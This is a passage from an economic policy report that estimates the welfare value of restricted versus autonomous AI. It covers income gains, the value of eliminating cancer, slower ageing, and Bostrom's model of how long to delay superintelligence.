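Agent World doesn't match the radical package either, because Sytsma's averages for it combine runs with fewer than one agent for every ten people and runs with thousands of agents per person. These runs can describe very different societies, even if each agent only matches one worker and firms pay both according to what they add to output. With one agent for every ten workers, people would earn 59 per cent of GDP, and most could still live on wages. With ten agents for every worker, people would earn 6 per cent.

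The other difference is that RAND measures GDP. This report uses the k-fold formula to convert RAND's ratios into welfare, with the results below. The second and third columns show how much Agent World would improve a year of life compared with Tool World, starting from today's average American income. The last two show a smaller gain as a share of Agent World's gain over a world without AI.

| Measure | GDP ratio of 3.55 | GDP ratio of 1.65 | Share captured by Tool World (3% gain) | Share captured by a 41% gain |
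|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 255% | 65% | 1% | 15% |
| Gamma 1 | 21% | 8% | 2% | 26% |
| Gamma 2 | 12% | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Gamma 3 | 8% | 5% | 6% | 54% |

At gamma 2, an economy 3.55 times as large makes a year of life 12 per cent better. The typical run gives more than half that benefit with less than half the GDP ratio. Both gains would be smaller by 2045, because ordinary growth would already have made people richer. Both are also calculated as if everyone shares in the extra output, but in Agent World much of it might go to the owners of the computing hardware.

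Tool World still captures only 4 per cent of the gain at gamma 2, because 3 per cent more income is a small improvement on any curve. The 41 per cent in the last column is the previous section's central estimate of the familiar income gain. It applies to 2050, five years later than RAND's figures, so the comparison is rough. Even so, replacing Sytsma's estimate of growth in the restricted world with this one raises the share at gamma 2 tenfold. Growth in the restricted world therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as growth in the unrestricted one in any estimate of how much a restriction would forgo.

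### The case for tools and the cost of delay

In *Keep the Future Human*, the essay behind the Tool AI proposal described at the start, Anthony Aguirre argues that people should build powerful tools instead of autonomous AI that can match or surpass them at everything. A system that lacks high autonomy, generality or capability can still be very useful. Examples include a program that excels at one scientific task and a general adviser that answers questions but takes no action.

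Aguirre's tools are less restricted than Sytsma's. They could include systems that act by themselves within limits, and larger systems made of several AI components that people can monitor. *Keep The Future Human* proposes that people make the key decisions and that systems come with guarantees about what they cannot do, including mathematical proofs where possible. For example, it might be possible to prove that a person can always switch the system off. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (May 2026), Aguirre adds legal liability and limits on access.

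Aguirre expects such tools to bring most of what people want from AI, because researchers who already understand biology or physics could use them to work much faster. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. Keep The Future Human quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody built larger ones. Webb is giving an opinion, not a forecast from a model, but the growth he describes is far more than the 3 per cent that Sytsma's tools add by 2045.

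Aguirre calls the longer wait for cures "a real cost", but thinks the wait is worth accepting because people can build more powerful AI later, when they know how to make it safe, and they might never recover from building it too soon.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replies that many people now alive would die because of a long delay. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Barnett also doubts that a delay would reduce the risk much, since aircraft and anaesthetics became safer through use. That comparison is weaker for a failure that nobody would survive to learn from. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. However, it counts only the interests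 of existing people and often favours a short pause before full deployment.

Barnett challenges Aguirre more directly by arguing that medical tools wouldn't be enough. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI machines, because they also depended on other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. Barnett therefore expects general-purpose agents to do far more for health than systems like AlphaFold. Barnett also thinks the agents' usefulness is inseparable from their danger, since an agent that can speed up the whole economy has the abilities people fear.

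The MRI example shows that new medicine can depend on distant parts of the economy, but it doesn't show that AI has to replace the people who work there, since engineers built the helium industry with tools. If Barnett is right about speed, though, the fastest cures need agents in so many industries that most people could lose their jobs, and the benefit of getting those cures years earlier belongs in the radical package. If agents in laboratories and drug factories would be enough, a limit on outcomes could allow cures that a strict ban on agents would delay.

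## Estimate the value of curing diseases

The value of getting cures sooner depends on what the cures are worth. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, a figure based on how people trade money against small risks of dying. Economists have used the same kind of evidence to value curing whole diseases.

### From a small risk to the price of a year

Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, give an example. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to take a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a fatal accident. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive $5 million for bearing the risk. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*, but it is based on what workers accept for a small risk of death, not for certain death.

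Jones values a year of life at $250,000 by spreading the $10 million value of a life evenly over 40 years, but people may value a distant year less than a near one. Discounted at 3 per cent, 40 years count as about 23, which raises the value of each to about $433,000. Anyone who uses this higher figure also has to discount the later years of each life saved, because otherwise the years add up to more than the value of the whole life.

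Murphy and Topel let the value of a year of life vary with age. In their model, a year is worth a person's income, the value of their free time, and the enjoyment they get from both beyond what these cost. For a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 and has free time worth another $60,000, a year is worth $373,000. The value peaks at about age 50 and falls by more than half by 80 because health declines. Retired people's years still have considerable value because the model counts free time.

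Strictly, these prices hold only for small changes. A worker who accepts $500 for a tiny risk wouldn't accept 10,000 times as much for certain death, and nobody can pay more than they have. In Bet On It's *From 0 to 50 Trillion in Two Weeks*, the economist Bryan Caplan offers everything he earns above $10,000 a year in return for living forever. Even that offer is limited to millions of dollars.

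Curing a major disease is a large change too. One estimate, described below, values the elimination of cancer at $16,282 per American per year. With Jones's function at gamma 2, someone who consumes the average $40,000 would pay at most about $11,600 a year for a gain of that size, because each further dollar given up reduces utility more than the last. The same person would want about $27,500 a year as compensation for going without it. Both of these figures are new calculations. Totals in trillions of dollars therefore show the scale of a gain, but they are not amounts that people would pay. A safer way to estimate the reachable share is to convert both life-years and income into utility before adding them.

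### What longer lives have been worth

Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 was worth $95 trillion to people alive in 2000 and those born later. Spread over the 30 years, that is about $3.2 trillion a year, or about half of GDP, which does not count any of this value. Half of the gain came from progress against heart disease. They value a permanent 1 per cent fall in cancer deaths at nearly $500 billion and a complete cure at about $50 trillion. All figures are in 2004 dollars.

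The figures for future progress don't subtract the cost of developing or providing treatments, which could be large. Between 1970 and 2000, growth in medical spending equalled 36 per cent of the value of the longer lives. For women over 65, the extra spending exceeded the value of the extra years.

But counting only deaths leaves out the benefit of feeling better. By 2000, American men of 55 were no more likely to die within a year than men of 49 had been in 1970. Murphy and Topel calculate that if they were also as healthy as those younger men, the better health was worth roughly twice as much to middle-aged people as the longer life. That assumption is a guess, since a falling death rate doesn't prove that people feel younger, but the omitted benefit could easily be as large as the costs.

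### The value of eliminating cancer

Philipson, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*, make the most detailed recent estimate for a single disease. They apply 2023 American cancer death rates to population projections for each age, which gives 30.7 million deaths from 2030 to 2064. They then estimate how many more years each person would have lived, and reduce that number because cancer survivors tend to die earlier than other people. The total is 380 million life-years, or about 12 per death.

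Philipson and colleagues then suppose that cancer deaths fall steadily to zero during the 2030s and never return. People who die of cancer before deaths reach zero lose 41 million life-years, so the gain is 339 million. They value each life-year at $580,000, a figure based on the US government's cost-benefit analyses, and arrive at $197 trillion.

The table compares this with slower and less complete success. The last column, calculated for this report, uses Jones's price instead.

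| Fall in cancer deaths | Life-years gained | Value at $580,000 | Value at $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% over 10 years | 339 million | $197 trillion | $85 trillion |
| 100% over 20 years | 289 million | $168 trillion | $72 trillion |
| 80% over 20 years | 231 million | $134 trillion | $58 trillion |
| 50% over 25 years | 131 million | $76 trillion | $33 trillion |

An 80 per cent reduction over 20 years has about 70 per cent of the value of the fastest elimination. The method values an 80 per cent reduction at 80 per cent of a complete one, and taking 20 years instead of ten keeps 85 per cent of the value. The familiar package therefore doesn't need a perfect cure. Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* that the hope in medicine is to turn cancer into a condition that patients can live with, as many now do with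 diabetes.

The lower price is better for this calculation. At $580,000 a year, the 30 years lost by a woman who dies of breast cancer at 45 instead of 75 are worth $17.4 million, far more than the $10 million Jones uses for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Philipson and colleagues also give a year at 85 the same price as a year at 50, which matters because cancer kills mostly older people.

Discounting reduces the totals further. Philipson and colleagues put the present value of elimination at $125 trillion, using a discount rate of 4 per cent and inflation of 2 per cent, for an effective rate of about 2 per cent. With Jones's price, the present value is $54 trillion. At the 8 per cent rate that Sytsma used for RAND, the original $197 trillion would be worth only about $40 trillion, so the two studies' totals can be compared only at the same rate.

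In Jones's function, one more year of life at today's average income adds 6 units of utility. On that basis, eliminating cancer adds an average of 0.17 units per American per year, as much as raising everyone's income by 20 per cent when gamma is 2. The 80 per cent reduction is worth as much as a 13 per cent rise in income, which is the total income gain after 25 years in the economists' general forecast.

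Yet life would remain quite recognisable. Cancer causes about one in five American deaths, so preventing all cancer deaths would raise life expectancy by roughly two and a half years, from 78 to about 81, which is still lower than Japan's.

### How much of the gain AI can claim

Philipson and colleagues assume that death rates stay at their 2023 level, but they report that the American cancer death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2023. If it kept falling at that pace without AI, the gains in the table would be roughly 30 per cent smaller. The 80 per cent reduction would then be worth about $40 trillion at Jones's price, equivalent to a 9 per cent rise in income.

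AI might also only bring forward a cure that researchers would have found anyway. The scenarios in the table imply that each year of delay costs about $6 trillion at the higher price and $2.5 trillion at the lower one. At the lower price, bringing a cure forward by ten years would add about $25 trillion, not the full $85 trillion. Insisting on laboratories led by people would also delay the cure, by eight years in the invented example used earlier. That delay would cost about $20 trillion at the lower price, leaving about three quarters of the value in the period to 2064.

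How many years AI could save in curing diseases depends on what slows the work now. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) argues that the obstacles in cancer research are missing data, the pace of biology, regulation and poor incentives, rather than a lack of intelligence, and that existing AI can already help with many of them. By some estimates, the time medical knowledge takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has hardly changed. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but the argument doesn't depend on that position.

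Parts of Javorsky's argument are too strong. Javorsky says that the growth of knowledge has not significantly reduced cancer deaths, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of a third. A large number of papers also doesn't mean that good ideas are plentiful. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. It took 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. More or better researchers might have noticed sooner.

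AI helps less when nobody has collected the data it needs. The AI news site Transformer points out that AlphaFold could learn from a huge, tidy collection of known protein structures. No comparable collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. A biopsy shows a tumour at only one moment, because measuring what is inside a cell kills the cell.

The sharpest disagreement is about clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and only a very large trial can distinguish such a small benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, testing a drug with twice the effect takes about a quarter as many patients. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get through the whole process in about a year, and notes that regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months.

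Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that a better drug makes a trial more likely to succeed without necessarily making it faster. Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is an example. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats whose bones respond much as people's do, and 84 per cent of final-stage trials succeed, compared with an average of 58 per cent. But fractures are rare, so a trial has to follow at least 10,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

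Cancer is an easier case than osteoporosis, because doctors can often see within months whether a tumour is shrinking. Teslo reports that for blood cancers, American regulators accept such early signs in about 92 per cent of approvals. Amodei's prediction is therefore more plausible for some cancers than for diseases that take decades to develop. But researchers still have to wait five years to learn whether a treatment keeps patients alive that long, unless they can find an earlier sign that reliably predicts it.

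Results so far are inconclusive. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, and the closest candidate was due for a decision in early 2027. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, but that the advantage may not last into later phases. Of all drugs that enter trials, about 70 per cent pass the first phase and about 10 per cent eventually succeed. If AI raised the first-phase pass rate to 90 per cent and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would rise only to about 13 per cent.

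Reform could do most at the approval stage. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in trials and review, and that AI will "jam or overload" the system if governments leave it alone. He wants regulators to set conditions now for accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests, and simulated comparison groups in place of some patients. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) adds the sensible condition that developers test such models against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models. Teslo would let most early trials begin once an ethics committee agrees, as Australia does, which people in the industry say is about twice as fast. These are all rule changes, so they fall within the narrow line.

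Problems getting treatments to patients could still limit the gain. Amodei thinks medicine has an unusually good record of getting new treatments to people, whereas Javorsky worries about patients who risk bankruptcy to get them. Philipson and colleagues assume that the fall in deaths reaches the whole American population, and they don't count gains in other countries. Transformer reports that more than 188,000 people worldwide die of cancer every week, and about 6 per cent of them are American.

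Jones's function can't simply be extended to the rest of the world, because at gamma 2 it implies, absurdly, that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death. A worldwide estimate should count life-years directly, or give each the same value wherever the person lives.

Of the scenarios in the table, an 80 per cent reduction over 20 years seems a reasonable optimistic case for the familiar package. Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded cancer research programme, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make a "massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it. Eliminating cancer during the 2030s would require rapid discovery and much faster trials, and no one has yet demonstrated either for cancer as a whole.

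### Whether medicine earned the past gains

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Caplan quotes, agrees that longer life has vast value. But he objects that Murphy and Topel compare the value of longer lives with the growth in medical spending as if medicine had caused the whole increase in lifespan. Caplan compares this to a spammer's offer. Someone might pay a fortune to live forever, but nothing for a bottle of medicine that a spammer says will do it.

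Murphy and Topel admit that some of the gain may have come from cleaner air and water. They also consider the case in which middle-aged men lived longer only because they learned that smoking was dangerous and smoked less. Since smokers enjoy smoking, these men would have given up some pleasure, and the net gain would be about half the value of the better health.

Hanson's objection doesn't change the value of preventing cancer deaths, because a year of life is worth the same however it was gained. But it weakens predictions about what research can achieve. Philipson and colleagues estimated that eliminating cancer would cost about $840 billion by multiplying an older estimate of drug research spending per life-year gained by 339 million life-years. If better habits produced part of the past gain, each life-year gained from drugs cost more than the older estimate. Future life-years could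 cost even more, since researchers may already have found the easier treatments.

The objection is weaker for any particular drug, because a controlled trial separates the drug's effect from changes in smoking or diet. An estimate of AI's benefits should therefore credit AI with the effects of specific treatments it helped to find, not with every fall in death rates after AI arrives.

### Why cures overlap

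Someone saved from cancer at 70 may die of a heart attack at 75. Philipson and colleagues allow for this by giving each survivor a limited number of further years, but the risk of dying from another cause makes estimates for separate diseases difficult to add together.

Suppose an older person has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year: 2 points from cancer, 3 from heart disease and 5 from everything else. If these risks never change, remaining life expectancy is one divided by the yearly risk, or ten years. The table shows what happens when each disease disappears. (The risks are invented.)

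| Cured | Yearly risk of death | Remaining life expectancy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10 years | None |
| Cancer | 8% | 12.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Heart disease | 7% | 14.3 years | 4.3 years |
| Both | 5% | 20 years | 10 years |

The gains from curing cancer alone and heart disease alone add up to 6.8 years, but curing both adds ten. A cancer cure is worth more once heart disease is cured, because more people live long enough to need it, and those it saves live longer afterwards. Murphy and Topel find this effect in American data, where the fall in death rates from 1970 to 2000 raised the value of further medical progress by about 18 per cent.

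The value of a cancer cure therefore depends on whether it comes before or after other cures. In the example, the cure adds 2.5 years if it comes first and 5.7 if it follows a cure for heart disease. Adding up the gains from separate studies of each cure would undercount the total life-years, while crediting every cure with its larger figure would count some of them twice. It is better to put all the cures into one table of death rates by age, calculate the total gain, and then divide it among the cures.

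The combined table also shows the ages people would reach. Real death rates rise steeply with age, so curing two diseases would add far less than the doubling in this example. But if enough cures together took most people past 100, the later years would need the same scrutiny as years gained by slowing ageing, even if each cure looked ordinary on its own.

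## Estimate the value of slower ageing and much longer lives

Curing several major diseases would let many more people reach ages at which the rest of the body is wearing out. A treatment that slowed ageing would delay cancer, heart disease and dementia together, so it could add more years than any one cure, and people would be healthier during those years. But it also makes the boundary of familiar conditions harder to draw, because the results could range from being healthy at 85, which most families have seen, to being healthy at 150, which is unprecedented.

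### Healthier lives and longer lives

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, estimate what Americans would pay for four kinds of improvement, each named after fictional characters:

- *Struldbrugg.* People live longer, but their health declines with age as fast as it does now, as happens to the miserable immortals in *Gulliver's Travels*.
- *Dorian Gray.* People live no longer, but they stay healthy for more of their lives.
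- *Peter Pan.* Ageing slows, so people live longer and are healthier at each age.
- *Wolverine.* A single treatment at 65 repairs some of the damage of ageing and makes the body younger.

The estimates rest on the same kind of evidence about small risks of death as those for curing cancer, with an average value of $11.5 million for an adult's life. In the model, a 40-year-old would pay about $199,000 for one more year of life expectancy in the Struldbrugg case, $334,000 for one from slower ageing, and $430,000 for one more year's worth of good health without living any longer.

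That helps the familiar package, because better health at ages people already reach is about as familiar as a benefit can be. An average 40-year-old American has 39.5 years left, which the model counts as equal to 30.4 years in full health. Closing the gap would be worth about $3.5 million to that person, compared with about $3.1 million for ten extra years from slower ageing. (Both totals were added up for this report from the published values for single years, with estimates for the years in between.)

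### Why ten years are worth almost ten times as much as one

Scott and colleagues estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion to the United States, including $7.9 trillion for people not yet born. Adding ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion, so the average value per added year is only 2 per cent lower than for a one-year gain.

Later extra years are worth less because they come further in the future and people discount them more. The value falls steeply in the Struldbrugg case because health also keeps getting worse. It falls more slowly if ageing slows, because better health makes an extra year more enjoyable and a longer life gives people more time to enjoy better health. For a 40-year-old, the tenth extra year is worth 14 per cent less than the first if ageing slows, but 25 per cent less if only lifespan increases.

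Even with slower ageing, the value of an extra year to a 40-year-old has fallen by 43 per cent by the thirtieth extra year. Multiplying $38 trillion by the number of extra years would therefore overstate the value of a very long life.

Scott and colleagues also find that a further ten-year gain in 2050 would be worth slightly more than the first, at $370.3 trillion. By then more Americans would be old, and older people will pay more for slower ageing because they benefit sooner. This makes ageing different from a single disease, which offers no further gain once it is cured.

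At an interest rate of 2 per cent, the ten-year gain is worth $7.2 trillion a year, about a third of American GDP in 2019, or 3.4 per cent of GDP for each extra year of life expectancy. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later paper by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, puts the figure at about 4 to 5 per cent for several countries. Three more years of life expectancy would therefore be worth about as much as the 13 per cent rise in income that economists generally expect from AI over 25 years.

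Fitt Insider (2026) reports a calculation by Silver Linings Bio that slowing biological ageing by one year would add $408 billion a year to American GDP. Scott and colleagues' value for one more year of life expectancy comes to about $750 billion a year. The two improvements aren't quite the same, but it makes sense that the GDP figure is lower, because GDP largely misses gains in health.

Even studies of what people would pay disagree. An older one valued a slowdown that added 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* describes this result and Scott and colleagues' $38 trillion as 270-fold apart, apparently because it treats the $38 trillion as a yearly sum and spreads the $7.1 trillion over 50 years. When Scott and colleagues use similar prices and discount rates and count only people over 50, they get $21 trillion for a comparable slowdown,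 three times the older figure. They attribute the remaining gap to the older study's assumption that the improvement arrives gradually.

Scott and colleagues generously assume that ageing slows for everyone at once and at no cost. The nearest thing to a real example in their paper is metformin, a cheap diabetes drug. If it worked as well for everyone as it seemed to in one study of older men with diabetes, taking it from age 75 would add about three years to life expectancy and would often be worth as much as eliminating cancer, or more. No large trial had confirmed the effect when they wrote. They suggest scaling the value down in proportion if the drug does less for people without diabetes.

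### Lives of 1,400 years

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much larger gain in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). People alive today have about 40 years left on average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If medicine could hold everyone's risk at that level for ever, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007).

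Bostrom asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for much longer lives. If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 if it succeeded, building it raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

Both limits count a year in the distant future as much as next year. With discounting, and a constant yearly risk of death, the value of a life is:

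Value of a life = 1 / (discount rate + mortality rate)

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a remaining life of 40 years is worth 1 / (0.03 + 0.025), or 18.2 years at today's value. A remaining life of 1,400 years is worth 32.6. Living 35 times as long is worth less than twice as much, and the largest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent without discounting to 44 per cent.

### The cost of waiting

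About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Anyone who proposes to delay a treatment for ageing has to weigh those deaths against whatever the delay makes safer. In Bostrom's model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant proportion each year, and people should wait until the risk has fallen to:

Risk at which to launch = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + s)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m1 is the rate after it, and s is the rate at which the risk falls. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would cut it by two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die in the meantime. Because these amounts are close, the best wait is only eight months, by which time the risk is just under 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years, and if it starts at 5 per cent,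 there should be no wait. A 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the best wait to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20 per cent and 11.3 years for 50 per cent.

The 2.5 per cent is much too high for the next few decades. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years people have left, which would be right if everyone had the same chance of dying each year. But most people die old, and the 62 million deaths a year are only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even after allowing for today's population to grow older, putting the real death rate into the formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 19 to about 7 per cent. The best wait is then about ten years instead of eight months. This correction is a new calculation, with no discounting. A real population still has good reason to launch immediately if the risk starts at 5 per cent, but the case for hurrying at 20 per cent mostly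 disappears.

The number of people who die while waiting also depends on what medicine can do in the meantime. Bostrom imagines a treatment, available within five years and without superintelligence, that slows age-related decline by 90 per cent. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. He doubts that such a treatment will arrive quickly, because drugs have to go through long trials, and he gives no probability for it. The example shows why slower ageing matters so much to a limit on outcomes. If familiar conditions include it, people can wait for the rest of the radical package with far fewer deaths. Otherwise, the limit itself keeps many of them from living to see what comes later.

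### Objections to counting only people now alive

Bostrom's model counts only existing people, so it gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this restriction alarming, partly because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. Haggstrom also objects that the model measures people's wellbeing and largely ignores what they want. Most people would probably think it mad to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. On this view, nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss.

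In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit adds that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The last is close to a preference for familiar conditions. Bostrom replies that AI could explain the new world to people, and that most of us already can't explain our own devices. That reply seems weak, since someone who doesn't know how a phone works can still know what it means to have a job or a grandmother.

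Another commenter points out that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. On the other side, a commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the restricted view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. It is useful in that role here because what people now alive would lose is part of the opportunity cost, though it can't settle how long to wait.

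Another objection is that very long lives may not be worth much more than ordinary ones. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. If that is right, the familiar package provides most of the value of longer lives, because it mainly prevents early deaths. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still want to live at 80, but it can't show whether they would still want to after several centuries.

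### How much the first twenty years capture

Bostrom's figures let us calculate how much of the gain from a very long life comes from a modest extension. Going from 40 remaining years to 60 adds 20 years, while going to 1,400 adds 1,360. If all years count equally, the modest extension captures 20 / 1,360, or about 1.5 per cent, of the gain.

With a 3 per cent discount rate, the formula above gives a value of 21.4 for a remaining life of 60 years. The 20 extra years are worth 21.4 − 18.2, or 3.2, and the full extension is worth 32.6 − 18.2, or 14.4. The first 20 years now account for about 23 per cent of the full extension's value. The table, calculated for this report, gives the equivalent figures for other extensions.

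| Extra years | All years equal | 1.5% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 9% | 13% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 17% | 23% |
| 30 | 2.2% | 24% | 31% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 34% | 43% |

Discounting affects the 20-year share far more than the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Bostrom allows for this possibility, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His main estimate of the effect, taken from health economics, raises the share from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent without discounting, and from 23 to 24 per cent with discounting.

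The assumption that everyone has the same yearly risk of death matters more. Suppose instead that everyone has exactly 40 years left today and would have exactly 60 after the smaller extension. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the 20 extra years would provide nearly half the gain from 1,400. Real populations lie between these cases, so 23 per cent is probably too low at that rate. But if the radical package also made each year of life twice as good, the share would fall from 23 to 7 per cent.

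### What longer lives would change

The next table helps sort these extensions by following an imaginary person who starts work at 22, has children at 30, retires at 65 and dies at 85, in a country where everyone does the same. It assumes that people spend the same share of adult life in retirement as now.

| | Today | 10 extra years | 50 extra years | 1,000 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at death | 85 | 95 | 135 | 1,085 |
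| Retirement age | 65 | 72 | 99 | 748 |
| Age at which children inherit | 55 | 65 | 105 | 1,055 |
| Generations alive at once | 3 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Population with the same number of births a year (today = 1) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 13 |

Ten extra years of life would require only reform. In an interview for Lifespan Research Institute's *The Enormous Economic Benefits of Targeting Aging*, Scott says that Americans in the top tenth of incomes already live 14 years longer than those in the bottom tenth. With ten more years, the poorest Americans would live roughly as long as richer Americans do now.

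Pensions would be the main difficulty. If people retired at the same age as now, workers would have to support them for ten more years. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), people respond to a rise in life expectancy by saving more for retirement, which lowers interest rates. The ratio of retired people to workers changes more than anything else in the model. But slower ageing would also let people work longer, as many already do. The IMF (2025) reports that people over 50 accounted for 90 per cent of the growth in Europe's workforce over the previous decade, or 17 million workers. Gruss and Noureldin (2025), in *Sustaining Growth in an Aging World*, estimate that better health among the over-50s could add about 0.4 percentage points a year to world growth up to 2050. Raising the retirement age to 72 would be unpopular, and unfair to anyone whose health had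 not improved, but governments know how to do so gradually.

With fifty extra years, a career would last 77 years. Few skills stay useful for that long, so people would have to retrain several times, and younger workers might wait decades for senior colleagues to leave. Children would inherit at 105, when they no longer needed help to buy a home or raise a family. Fifty more years of growth at 3 per cent would multiply a fortune more than fourfold. A US Supreme Court justice appointed at 50 could serve for 85 years instead of 35. Term limits and wealth taxes, which some countries already have, could prevent some of this, but the people in office would have the most to lose from them.

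With a thousand extra years, those tools look inadequate. Many dictatorships have ended only because the dictator died, and one who didn't age might rule for centuries. Births would have to fall by about 92 per cent to keep the population at its present size, so most people would rarely meet a child. Marriages, life sentences and mortgages would all need new terms. People might well find good answers to these problems, but nobody can check them against experience.

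These changes would arrive slowly. If ageing stopped completely in 2035, someone who was then 85 would not reach 135 until 2085. For the first thirty years or so, almost everyone would be at an age that other people had already reached, although many more of them would be old and healthy. This is a reason to count the early gains as familiar, even if the treatment eventually leads to unfamiliar conditions. It is not conclusive, because people would change their plans as soon as they believed the treatment worked. A 30-year-old who expected to live for centuries might put off having children, and an ambitious politician might stop looking for a successor.

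### Where to draw the line

There are at least three reasonable places to stop. Ten extra years fall within the narrow line. The Tony Blair Institute wants governments to aim for 30 more years of healthy life by 2050, which would raise healthy life expectancy to about 95. Many people would then live past 100, which only a small minority do today, so the goal falls within the broad line at best. With fifty extra years, a typical person would live longer than anyone ever has, so that extension falls outside both lines. At a 3 per cent discount rate, extensions of 10, 30 and 50 years capture 13, 31 and 43 per cent of the value of a 1,400-year life.

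The opportunity cost depends so much on whether the familiar package includes large cuts in mortality that it should be calculated both ways. If the familiar package excludes them, it still contains cures for particular diseases, better health in old age and about ten extra years of life, but only the radical package contains any further years. If the familiar package includes them, the radical package is better only in other ways, such as higher income. In Jones's model, this second version means halving the death rate in both packages instead of only in the radical one.

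The first version follows the definition of familiar conditions more closely, since very long lives would change families and politics in ways that known reforms might not be able to manage. The second suits someone who thinks living longer in good health is plainly a benefit at any age, or who cares only about the next few decades. It also assumes that people could develop the treatment without an economy run by AI agents.

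## Count the value of faster science once

Forecasts of AI's benefits often list science as a third gain alongside income and health, but adding a separate figure for it would mostly count the same gains twice. The previous estimates already include the value of a drug that slowed ageing, as extra years of life. If AI helps chemists design a better battery, electric cars get cheaper and people's real incomes rise, so a good income forecast already includes that gain.

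Jones and Tonetti's growth model and Sytsma's both include the new ideas that AI brings to research, so an income figure from either already includes the value of faster science.

### What may be added

Science needs a separate entry only for knowledge that people value for its own sake, such as how life began, and for practical benefits that the other estimates miss. For example, a cure for depression would make many years of life much better, but an estimate based on death rates would give it little value. Some of the benefit would still appear in income as patients returned to work, so only the rest should be added.

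Income and health can also overlap. Murphy and Topel's price for a year of life includes the person's income. If a cancer survivor goes back to work, an estimate that adds their wages to the value of their extra years counts the wages twice. Measuring income per person instead of total income avoids most of this double counting.

### How much growth comes from research

The heads of several AI companies expect AI's greatest benefits to come through research. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues that most of the value will come from AI doing ordinary work.

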